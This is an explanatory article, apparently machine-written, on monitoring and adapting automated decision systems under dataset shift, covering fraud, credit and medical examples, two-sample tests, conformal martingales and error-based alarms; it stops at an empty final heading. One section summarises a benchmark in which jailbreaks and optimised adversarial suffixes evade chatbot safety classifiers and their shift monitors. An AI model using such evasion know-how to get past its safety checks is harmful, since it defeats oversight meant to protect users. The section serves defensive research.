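# Adapting automated decision systems when the population of cases changes

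## How a decision system depends on the population it was calibrated on

An automated decision system takes in a stream of cases, such as card payments, loan applications or mammograms, and determines what happens to each one or who should review it. Its builders fit it to past cases with known outcomes. New cases may differ from those because fraudsters give up or change tactics, a flu season begins, or a hospital buys new scanners. Statisticians call such a change dataset shift. The practical problem is to detect the shift and correct the system while it keeps running, usually before the outcomes of the new cases are known.

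### The parts of a deployed system

The core of an automated decision system is a model that turns the features of a case (the amount of a payment, the age of a cardholder, the pixels of an X-ray) into a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the case is more likely to be positive, which means that it has the outcome the operator is looking for, such as fraud, cancer or a default. A threshold turns the score into an action, and many systems have more than one threshold. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a system with two thresholds on one frozen score. The system approves payments below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to an analyst. A routing policy is a rule that determines which model or person handles each case. Escalation means sending a case to a human reviewer or a stronger model.

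To find out whether the automatic approvals are sound, the operator needs someone to audit a sample of them. In Deng's scheme, the same analysts do these audits and handle the ordinary review queue. Their hours are limited, so audits immediately reduce the time they have for ambiguous cases, while the evidence from the audits comes later.

It comes later because the last part of the system, the label, is the true outcome, which takes time to learn. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a working fraud system, 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. In consumer credit the wait is 12 to 36 months, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), because the lender has to see how the loan turns out. Some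 labels never arrive. A lender does not find out, for example, whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Deng points out that two months with nearly identical scores can therefore require different policies if the evidence behind one of them is sparse or old.

### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the features of a case and Y for its outcome. The case population, meaning the distribution of cases that reach the system in a given period, is then a joint distribution P(X, Y), and it factors in two ways:

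P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

The textbook kinds of shift each change one of these factors and leave its partner alone.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August, when 0.1% of its patients have the disease. In January, the same detector flags 5% of patients. More patients have pneumonia, but an infected lung looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August. Lipton and colleagues argue that the label shift assumption suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms.

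Stucchio, who built a fraud detector for a former employer, gives a financial example in deliberately round numbers. At first, 10% of transactions were fraudulent. Out of every 1,000 transactions, the detector flagged 50 of the 100 frauds and 50 of the 900 good transactions, so half its flags were right. Then the fraudsters gave up, and the share of fraud fell to 1%. The detector had not been changed, but it now flagged 5 of 10 frauds and about 54 of 990 good transactions, so only 8% of its flags were right.

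Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, looked for it in Belgian in-shop card payments from March to May 2015. For every pair of the 92 days, they trained a classifier to tell which day a payment came from; if it succeeded, the days differed. The days fell into four groups that nearly matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays (with most Fridays), Sundays and public holidays, and school holidays. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compares three intensive-care datasets. For each pair of datasets, between 18 and 29 of the 48 measurements that vary over a patient's stay had clearly different distributions.

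Both results show only that the distribution of the features changed. Checking whether the relationship between the features and the outcome also changed requires labels. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) includes such a check on fraud data. Performance did not drop significantly in later periods, and a classifier trained to distinguish old cases from new ones did no better when it also received the fraud labels. This is about as clean a covariate shift as real data offer, yet the fraud rate still varied between 3.13% and 4.32%.

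Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so that a case with the same features now has a different outcome, or a different chance of it. In medicine, redefining a disease can cause this. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for characterising shifts, gives the example of sepsis, whose definition moved from the SIRS criteria (signs of general inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse) to the SOFA criteria (a score for failing organs). A patient with the same readings may count as septic under one definition and not the other. In fraud, the change comes from attackers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attackers who change the underlying fraud while preserving the statistical profile of legitimate payments.

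The definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap. During an epidemic, the probability of pneumonia given a cough goes up, as Lipton and colleagues note, so label shift changes P(Y | X) too. Under label shift, the new base rate (the overall share of positives) accounts for all of that change. Concept shift in the narrower sense is a change in P(Y | X) that a new base rate cannot account for.

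Real shifts tend to combine several kinds of change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, observe that a flu season changes how many people are ill, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change what the illness looks like, which breaks both the label-shift and covariate-shift assumptions. It is hard to tell from the outside which changes are present. In a widely used set of Bitcoin transactions, the illicit share falls from 11.6% to 0.3%, and Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, calls this a textbook case of label shift. But Maganti also describes recall (the share of illicit transactions that the classifier catches) as dropping while precision (the share of its flags that are right) holds up. If only the illicit share had fallen, a fixed classifier's recall would have held up and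 its precision would have dropped, as Stucchio's numbers show. The illicit transactions themselves had probably changed too, but some time steps contain as few as three of them, so the evidence is weak.

### Calibration and ranking

A model's scores are calibrated if they match how often cases turn out positive, so that about 20% of the cases with a score of 20% are positive. A model ranks well if it gives positive cases higher scores than negative ones, even if the scores aren't calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, which medical papers call the c-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

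Label shift does not change the AUC, which compares one positive with one negative regardless of how many of each there are. It does affect calibration, which depends on their proportions. Stucchio gives the example of a disease for which treatment makes sense once a patient's risk exceeds 5.26%. When 1% of people are infected, that risk corresponds to a raw score of 0.65. If an outbreak raises the infected share to 10%, a patient with the same score has a risk of nearly 40%. The order of the patients does not change, but a doctor who keeps the cutoff at 0.65 will send home many people who need treatment.

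Deployed and frozen models can lose calibration with little change in how well they rank cases by risk, which the c-statistic and AUC both measure. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. More recently, *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* followed a model of severe tooth loss, frozen in 2016, up to 2024. Its AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.850. Over the same years the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.006 to 0.789, so by 2024 the model predicted about a quarter more cases than occurred.

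Loan data show a similar pattern. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked loans no worse than before, though never well (AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66), but predicted and observed default rates differed by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Shifting all the scores by one constant on the log-odds scale removed 64% to 93% of that error. Finding the constant required the 2016 outcomes, so the shift helps diagnose the error, but a lender could not have applied it at the time. The researchers do not know why defaults rose. The dataset omits loans that were still unresolved, and that alone might have inflated the 2016 rate.

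*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020, partly explains why ranking is so stable. It distinguishes level drift, in which the overall risk changes and a new baseline repairs the model, from structural drift, in which the weights of individual predictors change and the model needs refitting. Of 37 adjusted associations between a predictor and death, 15 differed significantly between eras. Yet the fitted model as a whole had only level drift, because the individual changes partly cancelled out.

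This tends to happen, but not always. Van Calster and colleagues also cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more similar to one another, which made them harder to rank by risk.

### A screening example

Suppose a system screens 1,000 cases a day, of which 5% are truly positive. It escalates 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives to human reviewers and clears the rest. Then the share of positives rises to 15%, and nothing else changes.

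| Per day | 5% positive | 15% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 50 | 150 |
| Negative cases | 950 | 850 |
| Positives escalated (80%) | 40 | 120 |
| Negatives escalated (10%) | 95 | 85 |
| Total escalations | 135 | 205 |
| Escalation yield | 40 / 135 = 29.6% | 120 / 205 = 58.5% |
| Positives missed | 10 | 30 |

The escalation rate, the share of cases escalated, rises from 13.5% to 20.5%. The escalation yield, the share of escalated cases that prove to be true positives, almost doubles. In general, if π is the share of positives among all cases, the escalation rate is 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), or 0.1 + 0.7π, and the yield is 0.8π divided by the escalation rate.

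The 80% and the 10% stay the same because, as Lipton and colleagues prove, a fixed model's output depends on the outcome only through the features. If positive cases have the same features as before, the model treats them as it did before, and the same is true of negative cases. Under any other kind of shift, the two percentages can change.

Reviewers would see 70 more cases a day, with 80 more true positives and 10 fewer false alarms. They would not see the cleared cases, where the share of positives would rise from 1.2% (10 of 865) to 3.8% (30 of 795).

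### What goes stale

A system's calibration is stale when its scores or thresholds fit a population that no longer exists. In the screening example, if the scores were calibrated at the start, a case with a score of 20% now has about a 46% chance of being positive (the correction formula is derived later, with the case for re-weighting). The threshold is also stale, so an operator who chose it to keep positives down to about 1% of cleared cases no longer gets that rate.

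The reference distribution, the past data against which the operator compares current cases, is the third thing that goes out of date, and the change is harder to notice. A monitor calibrated to a 13.5% escalation rate will flag 20.5% as an anomaly until the operator updates that figure, even if 15% positives has become normal. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports closely related problems in 30 medical imaging tasks, where a change in disease prevalence disrupted the calibration, decision rule and performance estimates carried over from development.

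A score can be out of date even on the first day it is used. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that if an outcome grows steadily more common over five years of data collection, a model fitted to all five years matches how common the outcome was in the middle of the period, not at the end.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial of Google's system for reading mammograms. The team set the system's threshold on images from around 2016, then ran it at two London screening services from late 2023 without affecting patients. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. It still ranked cases as well as before,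 with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and new data. After about two weeks, the team raised the threshold.

They had to do so without knowing who had cancer. Their full definition of a missed cancer requires 39 months of follow-up, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in and aimed to keep the system within two percentage points of the first reader. At the first service, the system then recalled 6.7% against the reader's 4.7%, just meeting the target. At the second, it recalled 10% against 4.7% and missed the target. The first readers' rates had also changed between the two periods, from 3.8% to 4.7% at the first service and from 5.3% to 4.7% at the second. Kelly and colleagues suspect a combination of causes, including newer machines (in the older data, one newer model had a recall rate of 10.9% against 6.3% for its predecessor), human readers who had become more selective since 2016, and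 a changing share of cancers.

### Five responses

An operator can monitor the inputs and scores, which requires no labels, and raise an alarm when they depart from the reference distribution. Alternatively, the operator can monitor errors and raise an alarm only when labels show that the system's risk, its expected loss on current cases, has grown by more than a set tolerance. Re-weighting changes the weights of past cases or classes so that they represent the current population. Continual updating refits the calibration and thresholds as new data arrive, without waiting for an alarm. The operator can also escalate more cases, sending doubtful ones to people or stronger models until the scores are reliable again.

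The advocates of these responses disagree on three questions. The first is whether a rise in escalations from 135 to 205 a day means that the system is failing or that it is finding real positives. The second is whether anyone can estimate the reference population well enough to compare or re-weight against it when the data are old, selective or scarce. The third is how much people can learn about the system's current decisions from labels, which all describe past cases.

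## The case for monitoring inputs and scores without labels

A case's features and score are available as soon as the system handles it, but its label may take a month or a year to arrive. Suppose that in the screening example the share of positives rises from 5% to 15% overnight and labels take 30 days to arrive. The system then misses an extra 20 positives a day, or 600 by the time the first label from the new period arrives. Its scores change within a day, so an operator who watches them can ask reviewers to check a sample of cleared cases that same week. If the alarm was false, the operator has lost only the time spent on the sample.

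*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that late labels can delay or prevent alarms from a monitor that depends on them. In a simulated stream of 300 cases a day, a detector was set to raise an alarm when precision had dropped by more than 5%. With instant labels, it fired soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps of about 1.7 days each, and with delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never fired. However, none of the label-free monitors in the same simulation gave a reliable signal either, even as precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

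Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) make a different argument, from robotics, in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*. A bolt in a machine can loosen slowly until it falls out. The machine's success rate stays perfect until the moment of failure, but measuring the bolt would give earlier warning. They add that well-engineered systems compensate for small faults, so these faults can stay hidden until too many build up.

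Labels can also be expensive or wrong. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, point out that hospitals often cannot afford to have people label X-rays continually, so they use software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. A change in the patient population can affect that software too. For example, earlier research found more negative language in the notes of obese patients, so a rise in their number might distort the labels just when the operator needs them. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, notes that hospitals can't determine sensitivity and specificity in real time. It suggests recording image characteristics when a hospital accepts a model and re-evaluating the model when those characteristics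 change.

### Comparing a window with a frozen reference

The basic tool is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. To run one on a stream of scores, the operator first collects scores from a period when the system worked well and freezes them as the reference. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x. The operator then keeps a sliding window of the latest w scores, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives, and computes the same curve for the window, F_w(x). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

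D = max over x of |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|

D is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if the two sets of scores do not overlap. The operator raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. The operator freezes the reference because adding new scores would make it drift with the population.

In the screening example, 86.5% of scores are below the escalation threshold before the change and 79.5% after it, so the true KS distance is at least 0.07. With a large reference sample, a single test at the 5% level detects a change when the observed distance exceeds about 1.36/√w, where w is the number of cases in the window. That threshold is 0.043 for 1,000 cases, so a test on one day of scores would almost always detect the change. For 100 cases it is 0.136, and the test would usually miss the change. Longer windows can detect smaller shifts, but they take longer to fill with new cases.

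A score reduces a case to one number, and two quite different populations can have the same distribution of scores. Kernel tests look at more of the data. They usually work on embeddings, the long vectors of numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its score. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two embeddings are, for instance exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares similarity within the two samples to similarity between them:

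MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the window − 2 × average k between the two

If both samples come from the same population, cases resemble the other sample as much as their own, so the terms cancel apart from noise. To check whether the result exceeds noise, the operator shuffles the cases between the two groups many times and calculates the fraction of shuffles that give a value at least as large. This fraction is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the population has not changed.

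### How well two-sample tests detect shifts

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the comparison on which later studies, including that of Kore and colleagues, modelled their methods. They altered test images from two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects), in ten ways. They added noise, rotated and zoomed the images, inserted adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to fool a classifier) and removed some images of one class (a label shift). They varied the strength of the shift, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or all) and the number of test images available (10 to 10,000).

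Raw images have too many dimensions for a simple test, so they also compared ways of condensing the images. One method ran a KS test on an ordinary classifier's scores for each class and corrected for the number of tests. Another trained a domain classifier to tell old images from new ones and checked whether it beat chance. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% level.

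| Test images available | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier scores, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, all shifts | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier, all shifts | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Classifier scores, one class thinned out | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The classifier's scores did best overall, and every deployed classifier already produces them. In theory they are only sure to reveal label shift, but they also worked for many other kinds. The kernel tests did about as well as sets of simple KS tests. The last row of the table suggests that a change in the share of positives can be hard to detect. Removing images from one of the ten classes changes only a small part of the data, and the tests needed thousands of images to detect it reliably.

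Kore and colleagues found the same limit with 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. When they added extra male patients to samples of 4,000 X-rays, the test reached significance only at a 40% increase. With samples of 500, it never came close to significance. Sensitivity also varied between groups for reasons they could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase. A large radiology provider collects 4,000 X-rays in days, while a small one may need months, which is too long for an early warning.

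### Why daily tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If an operator runs one on fresh data every day, the chance of no false alarm in n days is 0.95ⁿ, which is 21% after a month and less than one in 100 million after a year. A stricter level delays the first false alarm but doesn't prevent it, because anything with a fixed chance of happening each day eventually happens.

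The same thing happens when the operator repeatedly tests one growing body of data. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated sequences of coin flips and computed a standard lower bound on the chance of heads, which should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound met that standard when they computed it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recomputed it as the data came in, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the sequences.

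The textbook remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm among all the tests. To allow for an unlimited number of days, the operator can make each day's share proportional to 1/day². But with a total of 5%, the monitor would then raise an alarm on day 100 only if the p-value was below about 0.000003, so it would miss a lot of real shifts.

How often monitors raise false alarms depends heavily on the choice of test. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew daily batches from an unchanging set of census records for 30 days. The population stability index, a histogram comparison common in credit scoring, raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 with batches of 100, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. The KS test raised them on an average of at most 0.4 days. A 5% test should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days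 by chance, so the setup was probably stricter than its nominal level. MMD also raised few false alarms, but with default settings it detected almost none of the real shifts that Singh introduced into one feature, age.

### Betting on whether the population has changed

Conformal test martingales limit the chance of a false alarm over a system's whole lifetime, however often the operator checks them. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposes using them to decide when a model needs retraining.

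The method begins with a measure of how strange a case is, such as its distance from the nearest training case. (Measures based on prediction errors also work, but they need labels.) When a new case arrives, its conformal p-value is roughly the share of cases so far, itself included, that are at least as strange:

p = (number of stranger cases + u × number of equally strange cases) / total number of cases

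Here u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the population has not changed, the new case is equally likely to have any rank, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After a shift, new cases tend to be stranger than old ones, and small p-values become more common.

An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the same simple bet as Vovk and colleagues, which multiplies the gambler's wealth by

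1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on small values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies wealth by 1.45 and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. While the population stays the same, the average factor is exactly 1 whatever the gambler does. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. After a shift that keeps the p-values around 0.2, each bet multiplies wealth by about 1.3, and the gambler passes 100 after 18 cases.

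Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, bounds the probability that wealth ever reaches c at 1/c when there is no shift. If the gambler had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100, she could stop there and would own more on average than the 1 she started with, which is impossible in a fair game. An operator who raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

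Vovk and colleagues tested this on wine data in which red wines followed white ones. Using only each wine's distance to the nearest training wine, without labels, the gambler's capital reached 100 after a median of 29 red wines. With strangeness measures based on errors in predicting the wines' quality ratings, it took between 55 and 720. Red wine differs from white in obvious ways, so this shift was easy to detect from the inputs.

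For harder inputs such as camera images, Luo and colleagues train a small neural network to predict which of two images is more recent. Without a shift, it is right half the time. Each correct prediction multiplies wealth by about 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so 13 correct predictions in a row are enough to raise it above 100. In a flight simulator and on a test robot, the method detected gradual changes up to 11 times as fast as an earlier martingale, and in all their experiments with a shift, the alarm came before the system failed.

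The guarantee covers false alarms but not speed, and a long quiet period makes the basic method slow to detect a later shift. A gambler who keeps betting against a stable population almost always loses. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, median wealth after a million unchanged cases was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, and the gambler would have to recover that loss before a new shift could raise an alarm. Vovk and colleagues address this by measuring wealth against its earlier low points, using a method called CUSUM that a later section explains. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) divided the gambler's wealth among bets that start at different times, which made the delay depend much less on the length of the quiet period.

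The choice of reference causes another problem. The classical method adds each new case to the comparison set, so after a shift the new population gradually becomes normal. If the shift comes before the first case, there is no change to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a system whose cases were 75% positive from the first day instead of the expected 25%, and the gambler's wealth did not grow even though the change was harmful. A fixed reference avoids this, but the p-values are then no longer independent, because they all depend on the same old cases, and the classical proof fails. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) offers a construction that restores a lifetime guarantee with a fixed reference.

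### A benchmark on safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested label-free monitoring on four classifiers that screen chatbot prompts for harmful content. Two were small (DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, with 86 million parameters each), and two were built on large language models (Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, and ShieldGemma, with 9 billion). Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in mixed languages, harmful requests inside long benign texts, real jailbreaks from public databases, and prompts with suffixes that an algorithm had optimized to fool a classifier. Leong ran each combination of classifier and shifted set with 20 random seeds and with windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs.

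The monitor was a sliding-window KS test with a frozen reference. To account for repeated testing, Leong ran it on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest KS distance in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 distances. A run counted as a control-validated detection if the alarm came after the shift and a paired stream without a shift stayed quiet.

By this standard the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. In the other 106 it fired too early, on the control stream, or both, but it did not miss any shift outright. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. False alarm rates on the control streams ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates are not independent estimates, because the thresholds and controls came from the same pool of prompts. More varied harmless traffic raises them considerably, as a later section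 describes.

The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. The small classifiers' scores revealed paraphrases after 28 to 35 prompts, and the larger models' scores did so after 70 to 86. For the optimized suffixes, DeBERTa was the slowest of the four and Llama Guard was among the fastest. A threshold or window that works well for one classifier may therefore work poorly for another.

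In Leong's tests of the other tools, MMD on embeddings detected all 120 shifts in a smaller experiment, each as soon as the window was full. A set of overlapping martingales cut false alarms to 1% or less without separate tuning for each classifier, but it caught only 57% to 77% of the shifts for the two large models. A simpler betting test caught every shift in the smaller experiment, but it took 35.7 prompts on average, compared with 27.5 for the KS test with the same reference data.

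These are good results, but Leong warns that they measure how well the monitor detects a change in scores that the experiment built in, not how well it detects a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so a classifier that worked perfectly would also have set off the alarm. In one of the five sets, the software cut the texts after 1,000 characters, so the classifier received only harmless text for two thirds of them, and the monitor detected that shift as well.

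A small follow-up suggests that the monitor can also miss harmful shifts. Leong collected 22 prompts whose suffixes had caused DeBERTa to score harmful content as safe, then streamed them through the monitor. The monitor failed to detect the shift in 38 of 40 runs, because a successful attack produces the same scores as a harmless prompt.

### The objection that many shifts do no harm

Critics of label-free monitoring argue that populations change all the time and that most changes don't matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that unnecessary alarms delay deployment and raise its cost. In their simulations, conformal martingales behaved much the same whether the share of positives drifted within a range the classifier could handle or into one where errors rose sharply. Prinster and colleagues, who work on these martingales, accept that the standard ones raise alarms over harmless shifts.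 *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that drifting predictions alone do not show that performance has declined.

Rabanser and colleagues had already found harmless shifts. Their tests found a significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. With another dataset, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one side and tested it on photographs of the same objects from the other side. The tests detected the shift easily, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

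Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, took two public chest X-ray classifiers and changed the embeddings only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A monitor on the embeddings raised an alarm in all six of these tests, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. When the team altered the images in 30 ways, the embedding monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. Changes in the average output best predicted how much the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) would worsen, but an embedding signal best predicted losses in AUC, so neither monitor is right for every kind of harm. Both classifiers fell short of the quality standard that the team had set beforehand.

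Defenders of label-free monitoring reply that an alarm is a reason to investigate, even if it doesn't prove harm. Kore and colleagues followed an X-ray classifier through the first wave of COVID-19 in 2020. Its average AUC barely changed, but a test that combined images and scores detected the shift after a delay. The stable average doesn't prove the alarm was false, because it covered only the 14 findings the classifier recognized. COVID-19 was not one of them, so the average could not show how the classifier handled patients with the new disease. Kore and colleagues think a hospital should re-evaluate its model during such a shift, regardless of the average.

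Proponents add that label-free alarms can show when a labelled sample no longer matches the population. Suppose a hospital checks a triage tool every month on 90 men and 10 women, because that is its usual mix of patients, and finds 7 errors among the men and 2 among the women, an error rate of 9%. If the mix then reverses and the hospital keeps the old sample, it will keep measuring 9% while the real rate is about 19%. With an alarm on the inputs, the hospital could detect the change and draw a new sample.

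Finding out whether a shift is harmful may take only a few labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using the domain classifier to find the new cases that least resemble the old ones, having people label those, and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for 0.1% to 1% of the cases.

This reply is persuasive where labels are expensive but available on demand, as when a radiologist can read a suspicious batch of X-rays the same afternoon. But a lender who gets an alarm about new applicants can't find out early which of them will default, and has to decide whether to act on the alarm alone.

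The reply also assumes that the monitors will raise an alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* includes a test on loan data in which only the outcomes changed, a pure concept shift. Every label-free measure stayed exactly at its baseline because all of them are calculated from features and scores. An operator who worries about concept shift therefore needs a regular supply of labels even when the monitors raise no alarm.

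## The case for alarming only when errors rise

An operator who regularly receives labels can measure errors directly, so an alarm can mean that the system has become worse rather than that its cases have changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should work this way. The operator first picks a tolerance and a loss, which scores each decision from 0 to 1 (in the simplest case, 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer). A shift is harmful if it raises the system's expected loss, or risk, by more than the tolerance. Otherwise it is benign, and the operator can ignore it, however much the features or the mix of outcomes have changed.

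### When a label shift does harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate a benign shift with two classes of points on a plane. Each class forms a round cloud, and the centres of the clouds are four standard deviations apart. The share of the first class then falls from 70% to 30%. A monitor of scores would easily detect such a large label shift. But the best classifier for the old mix misclassifies about 2% of points before the shift and 3% after it. The error rate changes little because few points lie where the clouds meet.

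They then move the centres to two standard deviations apart, so that the clouds overlap. The best classifier for a population with 25% in the first class has an error rate of about 13%. Its error rate doubles to 26% if that share rises to 75%, and drops to about 9% if the share falls to 10%. A label shift can therefore raise risk, lower it or leave it almost unchanged.

Whether a shift is benign depends on the choice of loss as well as on the shift itself. In the screening example, the system makes 105 errors a day at first (10 missed positives and 95 false alarms) and 115 after the share of positives triples (30 and 85). The error rate rises from 10.5% to 11.5%, which is benign if the tolerance is 5 percentage points. But if a missed positive counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the daily loss rises from 195 to 385 units, and few operators would call that benign. The framework allows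 for unequal weights and for a relative tolerance, such as a 20% increase in risk, but the operator has to choose both in advance.

### Comparing two bounds

The operator can't observe either the old risk or the current one, only the average loss in samples of labelled cases. The test therefore compares a cautious estimate of each. For the old risk, the operator takes n labelled cases from before deployment and calculates an upper bound. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

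U = average loss in the old sample + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance that the true risk is above the bound.

The operator needs a lower bound on the current risk that can be recalculated after every case. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance, and checking it repeatedly produces the false alarms described earlier. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval for each sample size, such that all the intervals contain the true value simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. One way to build such a lower bound uses imaginary gamblers again. For each candidate error rate, a gambler bets that the true rate is higher, and the bound is the smallest candidate whose gambler has not yet reached a wealth of 1/δ.

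Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give a simpler formula for normally distributed data. Adapted to losses between 0 and 1, it gives this lower bound after t labelled cases:

L(t) = average loss so far − 0.85 × √((ln ln 2t + 0.72 × ln(10.4/δ)) / t)

The operator raises an alarm as soon as L(t) exceeds U plus the tolerance.

Suppose a system made errors on 10% of 1,000 old cases, the tolerance is 5 percentage points and δ is 2.5% for each bound. Then U is 14.3%, and the alarm limit is 19.3%. If the system has made errors on 30% of cases since the first day of deployment, the lower bound changes as follows.

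| Labelled cases since deployment | Lower bound on current error rate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2% | No |
| 200 | 15.1% | No |
| 400 | 19.4% | Yes |

The system raises a false alarm only if one of the two bounds is wrong, so the chance that it ever does so is at most 5%. This limit holds however often the operator checks and whatever kind of shift occurs, including concept shift, even if the population keeps changing during the test.

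The drawback is that the test misses some harmful shifts. In the example, an error rate of 18% is 8 points above the old one, which exceeds the tolerance but not the alarm limit. The chance that the test ever detects it is at most 2.5%. Better bounds narrow the gap between the tolerance and the alarm limit. Hoeffding's formula assumes that losses vary as much as possible, while newer bounds adapt to how much they actually vary. In a simulation with 1,000 old cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas needed a margin of about 2.5 points with such a bound, compared with 4.3 in the example.

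They also tested the method on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, giving it digits that were blurred, shifted or crossed by a zigzag line. Only shifting consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 points, although it is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human eye. In a second experiment, a classifier gave each photograph a set of possible labels that was supposed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. They added artificial fog at three densities, and only the thickest consistently did more harm than the tolerance allowed. A monitor of inputs could have detected these changes but not sorted them by how much harm they did.

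### Why a late shift delays the alarm

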